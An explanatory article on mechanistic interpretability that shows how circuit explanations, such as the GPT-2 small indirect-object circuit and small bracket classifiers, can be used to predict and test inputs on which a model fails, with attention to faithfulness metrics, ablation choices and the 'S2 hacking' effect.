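# Predicting and Constructing Model Failures from Circuit Explanations

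## What a circuit explanation claims

A circuit explanation is an account of how a neural network performs a particular task. It identifies a small set of the network's internal parts as responsible for the task and states, in words or code, the algorithm those parts carry out. Such explanations come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. A language model acquires its algorithms while learning to predict text, so researchers have to work them out afterwards by experiment.

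An algorithm that handles ordinary inputs correctly will often fail on some unusual ones, and anyone who knows the algorithm can work out which. So a correct circuit explanation should let a researcher write down inputs the network will fail on before testing it on them. How far such a prediction can be trusted depends on what the explanation claims and how well the usual evidence for circuits supports it.

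### The parts of a transformer

Most of the circuits that researchers have studied in detail are in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. A common example in the literature is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. Mary is the indirect object (IO), and John, the repeated name, is the subject (S).

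For every token, the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream, which it updates from layer to layer. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and each component reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, expresses the vector after any layer as the starting encoding plus everything that components have added so far. Circuit research relies heavily on this sum, because it lets a researcher subtract one component's contribution and put a different one in its place.

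Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then copies a transformed version of the information at the heavily weighted positions to the token's own position. At the end of the example sentence, a head might put most of its weight on "Mary" and write a vector that makes "Mary" more likely as the next token. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. They transform the information already there and often retrieve stored facts. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads.

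At the last position, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, with higher logits meaning higher probabilities. Circuit studies usually summarize the output as a logit difference, which is the correct answer's logit minus the logit of one chosen wrong answer. If "Mary" gets 15 and "John" gets 12, the difference is 3, and "Mary" is about 20 times as probable as "John", because the ratio of the probabilities is e to the power of the difference. A negative difference means the wrong name is more probable. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) reports an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 sentences of this type, with the correct name scoring higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. But the correct name's average probability on those sentences was only 49%, and much of the remaining probability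 went to tokens other than the two names, which the logit difference ignores.

### Two claims in one

Researchers represent the model as a graph, with attention heads and MLP layers as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph that they claim performs the task. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues selected 26 attention heads. They claimed that these heads implement an algorithm that finds all the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining name.

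This finding contains two claims. The sufficiency claim is that these 26 heads can do the task more or less without the others. The algorithm claim is that they do it by discarding repeated names. The list of heads could be right even if the account of their computation is wrong.

More than one algorithm will always fit the sentences already examined. "Discard the repeated name" and "discard the subject of the last clause" both yield Mary for every sentence of the standard form. They give different results if an extra clause in the middle mentions Mary a second time. Discarding repeated names then leaves nothing to output, while discarding the subject still yields Mary. A bare list of 26 heads doesn't imply either result. Only the claim about the algorithm has implications for a new kind of sentence, so a predicted failure tests that claim.

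Most of the standard evidence concerns sufficiency. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers looking for the circuit behind a capability count it as a success if it recovers the model's performance on the dataset that defines the task. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes a common pair of checks in which researchers run the circuit alone to test whether it is sufficient, and run the model without the circuit to test whether it is necessary. Neither check involves the algorithm that the circuit is said to implement, so a researcher could state a different algorithm and both scores would stay the same.

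Some methods do take the algorithm into account. Causal scrubbing, which Barez and colleagues also cover, replaces a component's activity with its activity on another input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, then checks whether the behaviour stays the same. Wang and colleagues also tested individual heads and found, for instance, that the three heads they credited with copying names into the output do copy names generally, with a success rate above 95%, compared with under 20% for an average head. This is decent evidence about what single heads do, but weaker evidence about the algorithm the heads carry out together, particularly on sentences unlike the ones in the dataset.

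### Ablation

To run a circuit alone, a researcher has to remove the influence of every other component. The simplest method is to set those components' outputs to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later components depend on receiving something close to the usual average. Circuit studies therefore mostly use one of two less disruptive replacements.

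- Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a set of reference prompts. A head that would have passed on "Mary" passes on a blend of its outputs for many other names.
- Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on one other prompt. The researcher runs "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", stores the head's output, and inserts it into the run on Mary and John.

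Both remove the information that varies across the reference prompts and keep the information that stays constant, so the choice of reference prompts matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. The original sentences all repeat a name, so averaging over them would have preserved the signal that a repetition had occurred, and the circuit would not have needed to detect the repetition itself.

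Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argue in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the choice of ablation partly determines the task. After a mean ablation, the ablated parts of the model still carry the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Researchers who want the circuit to include the components that determine that a name comes next should use zero ablation. Both choices are valid, but they lead to different circuits and possibly different algorithms.

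### Path patching

Ablating a head changes what every later component receives from it. Path patching is more selective. It replaces the signal along one chosen route and leaves the head's other connections alone. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the technique under this name, ran it roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt with different names, and store what each component produces.
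2. Run the original prompt again, but feed the component at the end of the chosen route the sender's output from the second prompt.
3. Let everything after that component recompute as normal, and record the change in the logit difference.

Suppose patching the direct route from one head to the logits lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 1.5. That route was then contributing 2.0 of the 3.5. After finding the heads that act directly on the output, the researcher looks for the heads that feed into them, and works backwards towards the input until the circuit is complete.

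*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents path patching as a formalism for localization claims, which are claims about where in a network a behaviour arises. The term fits because path patching alone identifies only which heads are important, as *The Same But Different* (2024) points out. Determining what those heads compute takes other evidence, such as which tokens they attend to, and a good deal of human interpretation.

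### Faithfulness in numbers

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit, with everything else ablated, matches the full model. It is usually the circuit's average logit difference divided by the full model's. For the name-prediction circuit, Wang and colleagues found that the average was 3.56 for the full model and 0.46 lower for the circuit, so the faithfulness is 3.10 / 3.56 = 0.87.

Many later studies subtract a baseline, so that a circuit gets no credit for what the model would do with nothing in the circuit at all. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use this form:

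faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

If the empty circuit scores 1.0 in the invented case, the result is (3.4 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0) = 0.80. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the model, and 0 means that it does no better than the empty circuit. A value above 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does, which is a mismatch because the aim is to reproduce the model.

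The averaging can hide a lot. Here are four invented prompts, with the baseline left at zero for simplicity:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0.67 |
| B | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| C | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| D | −1.0 | 2.0 | −2.00 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.12 |

Dividing the averages gives a perfect score of 1.00, while averaging the ratios gives 0.12. On prompt D, the model outputs the wrong name and the circuit outputs the right one. The circuit therefore doesn't reproduce the model's only error in the set, and the score of 1.00 doesn't show this.

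Real circuits show the same sensitivity. When Miller and colleagues recomputed the score of the name-prediction circuit, averaging the ratios gave a substantially higher result than dividing the averages. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. When they ablated edges instead of whole heads, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median rose well above 100%. They regard that version as the best match to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. The 87% is a sound measurement, but it is specific to one choice of ablation and averaging methods.

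### Why a high average does not carry over to other prompts

Even on the original task, a high average score doesn't show that a circuit reproduces the model's errors. If a model answers 99% of the prompts correctly, the circuit's behavior on the other 1% barely affects the average. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports a faithfulness of 0.956 for the name-prediction circuit, but the circuit reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors.

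uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, went looking for the worst cases on purpose. They compared the full output distributions of circuit and model over a million pairings of a prompt with a replacement prompt, using the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions lie (zero if they are identical). The average for the name-prediction circuit was 5.15 and the maximum 14.64. Many of the worst sentences had someone giving a kiss or a necklace, and the two researchers suspect that components outside the circuit become active when the gift is romantic. Their replacement prompts differed from the originals in place and object as well as in names, which makes the test harsher than the one the circuit was built to pass. Still, a sentence about a necklace is hardly exotic.

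A circuit explanation can also fail on new kinds of prompt because of how researchers find circuits. They keep the components whose removal changes the output on the discovery prompts, so they leave out any component that has no effect on those prompts. A high faithfulness score on the same kind of prompt doesn't rule out that the model needs that component on other kinds.

Rai and colleagues measured how often this matters. They wrote variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter while keeping the task the same, and found a separate circuit for each variant. Of 136 pairs of variants, only 43 transferred in both directions, meaning each circuit stayed faithful on the other variant's prompts. In one task, the model reads a list of objects and the boxes that hold them, then has to name the object in a given box. For Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about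 the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. But in 86 of the pairs, transfer failed in only one direction, which could mean that one mechanism contains the other. Only 7 pairs failed in both directions, and none of those came from arithmetic or completing repeated sequences.

Scores can also rise when the prompt changes. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 0.895 for the name-prediction circuit on the kind of prompt it was found on, and 2.586 on sentences that mention the indirect object three times. On those sentences, the circuit still favoured the right name, while the full model was much less sure of it than before.

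A high score also doesn't show that there is a single algorithm to find. Rai and colleagues mixed equal numbers of addition problems and box questions, then ran a standard discovery method on the mixture with the model Llama-3.1-8B. It returned a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on the addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Circuits found on each task separately were nearly useless on the other, at −0.17 and 0.12. Someone who saw only the combined circuit and its scores might well have described it as a single algorithm.

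Testing a predicted failure avoids several of these difficulties. The researcher runs the intact model, so the result does not depend on a choice of ablation, and derives the test prompt from the stated algorithm instead of the dataset used to find the circuit. This test is more likely to expose a false claim about the algorithm than measuring faithfulness on familiar prompts. However, a model can fail on an odd sentence for many reasons, so a failure supports the explanation only if the model succeeds on equally odd sentences where the explanation predicts no failure.

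## From an explanation to an input that should fail

Bracket matching is a convenient task for deriving a predicted failure because the correct rule is short and anyone can check the answers by hand. The rule uses a running total that starts at zero, goes up by one for each "(" and goes down by one for each ")". A string of round brackets is balanced if the total never falls below zero and ends at zero.

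Suppose a researcher studies a small network that classifies such strings and concludes that it only compares the number of "(" with the number of ")". If that is right, the network ignores order, and it should accept any string with equal counts, even one where a closing bracket comes too early. There are 16 strings of length four, and six of them have equal counts:

| String | Running total | Count rule | Correct answer |
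|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | balanced | balanced |
| `()()` | 1, 0, 1, 0 | balanced | balanced |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | balanced | unbalanced |
| `)(()` | −1, 0, 1, 0 | balanced | unbalanced |
| `)()(` | −1, 0, −1, 0 | balanced | unbalanced |
| `))((` | −1, −2, −1, 0 | balanced | unbalanced |

The explanation therefore predicts that the network will falsely accept the strings in the last four rows and classify the other 12 correctly.

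### The failure set

On input x, the explained algorithm gives the answer h(x), the model gives M(x), and the true answer is y(x). The failure set contains every x for which h(x) ≠ y(x). M doesn't appear in this definition, so a researcher can work out the whole set without running the model.

A failure set can be large even when the algorithm looks accurate. The count rule wrongly accepts about 12% of all strings of length 40, so a network that ignored order completely would still classify about 88% correctly.

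Sometimes the algorithm gives no answer, as when its rule is to discard repeated names and the sentence repeats both names. Such an input still belongs in the failure set, but we can't predict from the explanation which wrong answer the model will give.

On an input from the failure set, the model and the explained algorithm should give the same wrong answer. These inputs differ from the worst cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for, where the circuit and the full model disagree.

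### The procedure

1. State the algorithm precisely enough to write it as a short program. "The network keeps track of nesting" is too vague to give an answer on an odd string, while "the network compares the two counts" gives one for every string.
2. List what the algorithm takes for granted about its input. The count rule works only if no closing bracket comes too early. Explanations that researchers found on template sentences usually have more assumptions than anyone wrote down, because a template fixes the word order, the length and the number of names all at once.
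3. Find inputs that break one of these assumptions, changing as little else as possible.
4. Write down h(x) for each input before running the model. Otherwise it is easy to make up a story afterwards for whichever errors appear.
5. Build control inputs. A good control for `())(` is `()))`, which has the same early closing bracket but unequal counts, so the count rule correctly rejects it. If the network accepts both strings, it is probably just bad at noticing early closing brackets, whatever it does with the counts. For sentences that mention the indirect object a second time, Wang and colleagues used controls that mention the subject again instead.
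6. Run the full model, with nothing ablated, on the test inputs and the controls.
7. Check the components. The explanation has implications for their activity as well as for the final answer. On `())(`, the part that supposedly carries the difference between the counts should register no difference. If it registers a large one and the network accepts the string anyway, the predicted error has occurred for some other reason.

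Researchers sometimes skip the last step because the error itself looks convincing, but quite different computations can produce the same wrong answer.

A miss occurs when the model answers correctly on an input from the failure set. The explanation may be wrong about the algorithm, or it may be right about the circuit while a component outside the circuit supplies the correct answer. The component check also helps distinguish these cases, because it shows whether the circuit did what the explanation claims.

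### Scoring the predictions

Five numbers describe how well the predictions did.

- The hit rate is the share of tested inputs from the failure set on which the model is wrong, M(x) ≠ y(x).
- The exact hit rate is the share of those inputs on which the model gives the very answer that the algorithm gives, M(x) = h(x).
- The base error rate is the share of control inputs on which the model is wrong.
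- Lift is the hit rate divided by the base error rate. A lift of 1 means that the predicted failures are no more common than errors on the controls.
- Coverage is the share of all the model's errors, over some stated collection of inputs, that fall in the failure set.

Suppose the bracket network accepts three of the four strings in its failure set and rejects `))((`. It also wrongly accepts two strings with unequal counts, `(()(` and `()((`. The hit rate is 3/4, or 75%. With so few strings, all 12 outside the failure set can serve as controls, which gives a base error rate of 2/12, or about 17%. The lift is 0.75 / 0.167 = 4.5. Three of the network's five errors are in the failure set, so the coverage is 60%.

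The exact hit rate here is also 75%, because a classifier with two possible answers has only one way to be wrong. With a language model, the two rates can differ widely. If the explanation predicts "John" and the model outputs "the", that is a hit but not an exact hit. Exact hits are better evidence for the explanation, since a model that fails only because the sentence is strange could output any of thousands of wrong tokens. Exact hits lose this advantage in the many circuit studies that compare only two candidate answers.

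Each of these metrics can be misleading on its own. An explanation whose algorithm was wrong on every input would have 100% coverage, but its hit rate would equal the model's overall error rate. A failure set of three contrived sentences might have a 100% hit rate but include none of the errors the model makes in normal use. Lift is unstable when the controls produce almost no errors, because one extra error among them can halve it, so it makes sense to publish both underlying rates and the number of inputs behind each.

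Counting only errors also discards information. Suppose the logit difference averages 3.5 on ordinary prompts and 0.5 on the test prompts, but never drops below zero. The hit rate is then zero, even though most of the right answer's lead over the wrong one is gone, as predicted from the explanation. Reporting the change in the logit difference alongside the hit rate preserves this information.

### Three routes to failure

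An input can be in the failure set because it violates an assumption, because it activates the circuit in the wrong context, or because the mechanism computes too little. The reason affects where to look for inputs and what a fair control would be.

A circuit for closing lists in Python code provides examples of a violated assumption and of a mechanism that computes too little. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe transformers that they trained at OpenAI with most of the weights held at zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, and a person can trace them. One task is to close a flat list with "]" and a nested list with "]]". In outline, the circuit works as follows:

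1. Every "[" token activates an open-bracket detector.
2. An attention head in layer 2 spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far. It therefore computes the detector's average, which it writes to one channel (one entry) of the residual stream.
3. A head in layer 4 compares this average with a threshold, and the model outputs "]]" only if the average is above it.

The average is roughly the number of "[" tokens divided by the total number of tokens. Suppose the threshold is 0.07. A 20-token input ending in a flat list has an average of 1/20 = 0.05, so the model correctly outputs "]". A 20-token input ending in a nested list has an average of 2/20 = 0.10, so the model correctly outputs "]]".

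This algorithm assumes that every "[" in the text belongs to the list the model is about to close. A stray "[" in a comment above a flat list violates that assumption. If the comment brings the text to 25 tokens, two of them open brackets, then 2/25 = 0.08 is above the threshold, and the model should close the flat list with "]]". Gao and colleagues built a prompt of this kind, and the model made the predicted mistake. They illustrate the attack with one prompt, which shows that the failure exists but not how often it occurs. A natural control would be the same comment with another symbol in place of the bracket.

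The same circuit also computes too little, because it represents depth with a single average that depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 2/40 = 0.05, the same as for the short flat list. If this explanation is right, the model will then wrongly close the nested list with "]". Gao and colleagues tested this on the full, unpruned model and found that it stopped preferring "]]" once the list was long enough. They also did the component check and found that the activation of the channel that holds the average shrank as the list grew. They report that the effect on the output correlates exactly with this activation. A stronger test would be to set the channel back to its short-list value and see whether "]]" returned. Long flat lists would make good controls, since their average is lower still and "]" remains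 the right answer.

These are favourable conditions for predicting failures. Gao and colleagues trained the models to be easy to interpret, using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability need. They also chose the three circuits they examined by hand because they seemed simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. Few circuits in ordinary models have such a complete account of their arithmetic. The long-list prediction depends on that account, because someone who knew only that the circuit "counts nesting depth" would have had no reason to try long lists.

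The last way a circuit can cause a failure is by becoming active where its usual effect is wrong. For instance, a circuit that makes later years more probable might do so in a sentence that needs an earlier one. Predicting this kind of failure requires knowing what activates the circuit, and many explanations don't cover that. If researchers found the circuit using one sentence template, it was active on every example they looked at, so they had no inactive cases for comparison. Suitable test inputs contain whatever seems to activate the circuit but have a different correct answer from the one it promotes. The controls should have the same correct answer as the test inputs but lack the activating feature.

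These routes can overlap. The long nested list, for example, could also be described as violating an unstated assumption that lists are short. In practice, it matters more how unusual the input has to be. Long lists are ordinary in Python, so a mechanism that computes too little may well cause errors in normal use. Comments that end in an unmatched bracket are much rarer, so failures that depend on them will probably have low coverage.

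### A bracket classifier with two checks

The bracket network in the toy example has a real counterpart. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reverse-engineered a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets. ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, uses a classifier of the same design as an exercise. The design has three layers with two attention heads each. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so the heads in the last layer are 2.0 and 2.1. Unlike GPT-2's heads, these can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

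According to arena-in-12-weeks' *Understanding models trained on small tasks*, a set of study notes for the course, the classifier makes two checks. The first is whether the string has equal numbers of "(" and ")". Head 0.0 reads the string and writes opposite vectors for the two brackets, which add up to a tally. The MLP layers convert the tally into something close to a yes or no, and head 2.0 copies the result to the position where the model reads off its answer. The second check, which relies mainly on head 2.1, is whether any ending of the string contains more "(" than ")", as the final bracket of `())(` does. When the counts are equal, this is equivalent to testing whether the running total ever falls below zero.

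The notes support this division with measurements on 3,604 strings. Head 2.0 contributes most to the "unbalanced" answer when the counts differ, and head 2.1 contributes most when some ending of the string has too many opening brackets. But the roles overlap, and arena-in-12-weeks describes the evidence as stronger for the counting check than for the check on endings.

The Redwood researchers found a mistake in the simple account of head 2.0 by looking at the kind of string on which the toy example predicts failures. The head pushes the output towards "unbalanced" when a string with equal counts starts with ")". If it only compared the counts, it would push towards "balanced" on all four strings in the toy failure set. The researchers concluded that it also checks whether the first bracket is an opening one. Under the revised account, head 2.0 on its own would wrongly accept only `())(`,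 because the other three strings start with ")". At length 40, the revision reduces the share of strings that the head would wrongly accept from about 12% to about 6%.

The revision also raised the explanation's causal scrubbing score from 88% to 93%. A score of 100% would mean that the swaps the explanation permits do not hurt the model's performance. The researchers noted that the 88% score alone would not have shown that anything needed fixing. In their dataset, strings with equal counts usually pass the first-bracket test too, so the wrong description scored nearly as well as the better one. Looking directly at strings on which the two descriptions disagree revealed the difference.

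Every string that passes both checks is balanced, so h(x) = y(x) for every x and the failure set is empty. The explanation at this level therefore predicts that the classifier never makes a mistake. This is nearly true on random strings, where its accuracy is 99.99%, but the classifier performs poorly on strings that its trainers designed to be difficult. Predicting those errors requires a more detailed account of how it carries out the checks.

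Head 0.0 computes the proportion of opening brackets, whereas a textbook program would keep a count. An ending with m closing brackets and m + 1 opening brackets always has one opening bracket too many, but its proportion of opening brackets, (m + 1)/(2m + 1), falls toward the allowed maximum of 50% as m grows. The proportion is 100% for m = 0 and 19/37, or 51.4%, for m = 18. Head 0.0 also puts some of its attention on brackets before the ending, which narrows the margin further. A perfect threshold would still catch the violation, but a trained network only approximates one.

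This suggests trying `())(` followed by 18 copies of `()`. The string has 40 brackets, equal counts and an opening bracket at the start, and only one of its endings breaks the rule, by 1.4 percentage points. A suitable control is `()`, then 18 closing brackets, then 18 opening brackets, then `()`. It matches the first string in length, bracket counts and first bracket, but its worst ending is 95% opening brackets, so the classifier should reject it easily. Both strings are derived from the explanation, not taken from reported results. arena-in-12-weeks leaves the search for adversarial strings as an optional exercise.

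The explanation implies that errors should become more common as the margin shrinks, but not that any particular string will fool the classifier. To test this, a researcher would sort many unbalanced strings by margin and compare the error rates of those with the smallest and largest margins. This amounts to measuring lift without a failure set.

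## Indirect object identification: prompts that repeat both names

Wang and colleagues worked out what most of the heads in GPT-2 small's name-prediction circuit do, then used their explanation to write sentences that should mislead the model. These sentences repeat the indirect object's name as well as the subject's. The model made many more mistakes on them but still chose the right name about three times out of four, which is hard to account for with their explanation.

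### The 26 heads

For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the algorithm lists the names (Mary, John, John), removes the repeated one and outputs the other. Wang and colleagues match these steps to seven classes of attention heads. In the table below, S1 and S2 are the first and second "John", and END is the final token, "to". Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

| Class | Heads | Position | Function |
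|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | Attend to S1 and write its position |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | The token after S1 | Copy information about S one token forward |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | Attend to the token after S1 and write the position of S1 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | Attend to S2 and steer the name movers away from S |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | Attend to IO and copy it to the output |
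| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | Contribute more when the name movers are missing |

A head belongs to the circuit only at the position listed for it. Head 3.0, for example, runs at every token in the sentence, but the circuit includes only what it does at the second "John".

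At that token, the duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. The induction heads provide the same information indirectly. At "went", the previous-token heads record that the preceding token was "John". At the second "John", the induction heads match this record, attend to "went", and write position information as well.

At the final token, the S-inhibition heads put about half of their attention (0.51 on average) on the second "John" and copy the position information from there. This information becomes part of the name movers' query, the vector that determines where a head attends. With this query, the name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary" and little on "John", which raises the score of "Mary". When Wang and colleagues patched the route from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, the name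 movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The remaining two classes are harder to fit into a three-step explanation. The negative name movers work against the right answer, and Wang and colleagues could only speculate that they stop the model from being too confident when it is wrong. The researchers found the backup name movers when they removed all three name movers at once to see whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5% because these backup heads had taken over.

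### The signal to avoid John

To find out what the S-inhibition heads pass on, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. They found a name signal, which identifies the name to avoid, and a position signal, which identifies the place to avoid. An altered sentence can reverse one signal and keep the other. Swapping the first two names, for instance, moves the first "John" to a different place but leaves John as the repeated name. The logit differences after each replacement were as follows:

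| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From a random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these six numbers well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99n

Here p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, while n is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed name signal. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the name signal. When both are reversed, the model favours "John" nearly as strongly as it favoured "Mary" with the original signals.

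*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also treats the position signal as dominant, and describes it as "don't attend to the first name" or "don't attend to the second name", depending on where the subject appears in the opening clause. Wang and colleagues traced this signal to the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching altered positions into those heads lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching in a different name at the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

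The position signal probably encodes how far back the first "John" is, since adding words to the start of the sentence made almost no difference (3.56 before and 3.57 after). The researchers only say they expect this, and they did not work out exactly what either signal contains.

### Deriving the prediction

The three-step algorithm rules out names only by repetition, so if the prompt mentions Mary a second time before the final clause, the algorithm has no name left to output.

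The account of the heads leads to a more detailed prediction. At the second "Mary", the duplicate-token and induction heads should do what they do at the second "John", and write a pointer to the first "Mary". The S-inhibition heads then have two pointers available, one against each name. Suppose that a share w of what they copy comes from the second "John" and the rest from the second "Mary". The copied signals against "Mary" are the reverse of the usual ones, so p and n both become w − (1 − w), or 2w − 1. Putting this into the sum above gives

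logit difference ≈ 3.3 × (2w − 1)

If the heads copy only from the second "John", w is 1 and the extra mention has no effect. If they copy equally from both, w is 0.5, so the signals cancel and the model should prefer "John" in about half the sentences.

The explanation doesn't determine w. On ordinary prompts, the second "John" is the only repeated name, the most recent name, and the subject of the final clause. Any of these properties could attract the S-inhibition heads, and Wang and colleagues list these heads' attention patterns among what they do not understand. So the explanation can be used to predict that repeating "Mary" will hurt performance, and to set a rough ceiling on the damage if the model treats the two names alike, but not to predict the actual amount.

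### The test

Wang and colleagues made their test prompts by adding a short sentence about the indirect object. For example, they put "Mary had a good day" between a statement that John and Mary went to the store and an unfinished sentence in which John gives someone a bottle of milk. They used five such additions, including "Mary was tired" and "Mary enjoyed being with a friend", all chosen to be unrelated to the rest of the text. For the controls, they used the same additions with John's name in place of Mary's.

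| Prompts | Mentions of IO | Mentions of S | Logit difference | Average probability of IO | S scored above IO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 2 | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra S (control) | 1 | 3 | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra IO (test) | 2 | 2 | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The hit rate is 23.4% and the base error rate is 0.4%, so the lift is 23.4 / 0.4 = 58.5. Because the base rate is rounded, the true lift could be anywhere from about 52 to 67. Comparing the test sentences with the standard prompts instead gives a lift of 33. By any of these figures, repeating "Mary" causes many errors the model would not otherwise make.

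The average logit difference fell by 2.32, or 65%. At these averages, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John" on standard prompts and 3.4 times as probable on the test sentences. In the formula above, a logit difference of 1.23 corresponds to a w of about 0.69, so the S-inhibition heads would take roughly two thirds of their signal from the second "John" and one third from the second "Mary". This calculation assumes that nothing else in the model changes, which is surely too simple, but it shows that a fairly uneven split would be enough to explain the result.

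The model still answered correctly on 76.6% of the sentences in the failure set. If the extra mention had cancelled the cue completely and the model had no other way of choosing, its accuracy should have been near 50%.

The control rules out the possibility that simply adding a sentence confuses the model. Mentioning John a third time helped a little, as one would expect if repetition counts against a name. But the control also differs in a way that could matter, because the previous "John" is one sentence before the final one, rather than two as in the test prompts. If the duplicate-token heads are worse at matching names over longer gaps, the model will do worse on the test prompts even if the second "Mary" has no effect. Adding "Sarah had a good day" instead would keep the longer gap without repeating Mary, and a sentence about the weather would do so without introducing another name.

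Wang and colleagues cautioned that the sentences are so simple that someone could have found them without the circuit, given enough effort. They also did not fully understand how the sentences mislead the model. They found that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". Neither the standard prompts nor the reference prompts used for ablation contain a second "Mary", so their analysis of the circuit had not covered this case.

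This observation is still useful as a component check. Under the explanation, a rival signal reaches the name movers only if the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary", and an error caused by general confusion would not particularly lead them to do so. The evidence would be stronger if the heads attended more to the second "Mary" on sentences where the model failed than on those where it succeeded. A researcher could also block only the S-inhibition heads' attention to that token and see whether the logit difference returned to about 3.5.

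### DoubleIO and TripleIO

Nainani and colleagues studied the problem again in 2024, using 200 examples each of two kinds of prompt. DoubleIO prompts mention the indirect object twice, like Wang and colleagues' test sentences. TripleIO prompts mention it three times and the subject twice.

On DoubleIO, GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher probability about 89% of the time, so the hit rate was about 11%. That is less than half the rate Wang and colleagues found.

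TripleIO is a harder test because it can point to a specific wrong answer. Read literally, the three-step algorithm again removes both names and outputs nothing. But the heads don't delete names. They raise and lower scores, and a name that occurs more often should presumably attract more suppression. On that reading, three mentions of Mary outweigh two of John, so the algorithm should return "John" and the logit difference should be negative. It was 1.227, which is about a third of its value on standard prompts but still clearly in favour of "Mary". (It is a coincidence that this almost equals the 1.23 in the table above, where the sentences mention Mary only twice.)

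So a third mention of the indirect object didn't make the model switch to the subject. This result counts against any version of the explanation in which the model tallies each name's occurrences and picks the rarer one. It is less of a problem for the account of individual heads, since the S-inhibition heads could favour the second "John" for reasons unrelated to the tally. In that case, the three-step algorithm omits the part of the mechanism that decides the answer on these prompts.

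Nainani and colleagues also ran the circuit alone, and it did far better than the full model. If the circuit implements the algorithm, it should have failed at least as badly, because it has no other mechanism to use. Its logit difference was 2.722 on DoubleIO and 3.174 on TripleIO, where the full model's was only 1.227. Wang and colleagues' circuit had scored about 3.10 on ordinary sentences, so TripleIO seems to have caused the circuit no difficulty.

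### S2 hacking

Nainani and colleagues named the cause S2 hacking, after the second mention of the subject. The circuit gets the right answer because ablation removes the evidence that would have misled it. On the sentence about Mary's good day, this happens as follows:

1. At the second "John", the duplicate-token and induction heads run normally, because the circuit includes them at that position. They write the pointer to the first "John".
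2. At the second "Mary", the same heads would normally write a pointer to the first "Mary". The circuit does not include them at this position, so the ablation replaces their output with an average that contains no such pointer.
3. At the final token, the S-inhibition heads therefore find a repetition signal at the second "John" and none at the second "Mary". They attend mainly to "John".
4. The name movers receive a signal against "John" alone, so they attend to "Mary" and copy it.

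In the full model, the heads at the second "Mary" are intact and the S-inhibition heads receive both signals, which lowers the logit difference. Standard prompts have no second "Mary" for the ablation to affect, which explains why nobody had encountered S2 hacking while studying them.

The label "S2" contributes to the problem. A researcher decides which token is S2 by reading the sentence and working out who the subject is. Keeping the duplicate-token heads at S2 and ablating them everywhere else therefore marks, in effect, which repeated name the circuit should discard. This adds no information on ordinary prompts, where only one name is repeated, but on DoubleIO and TripleIO it supplies the information that the task requires.

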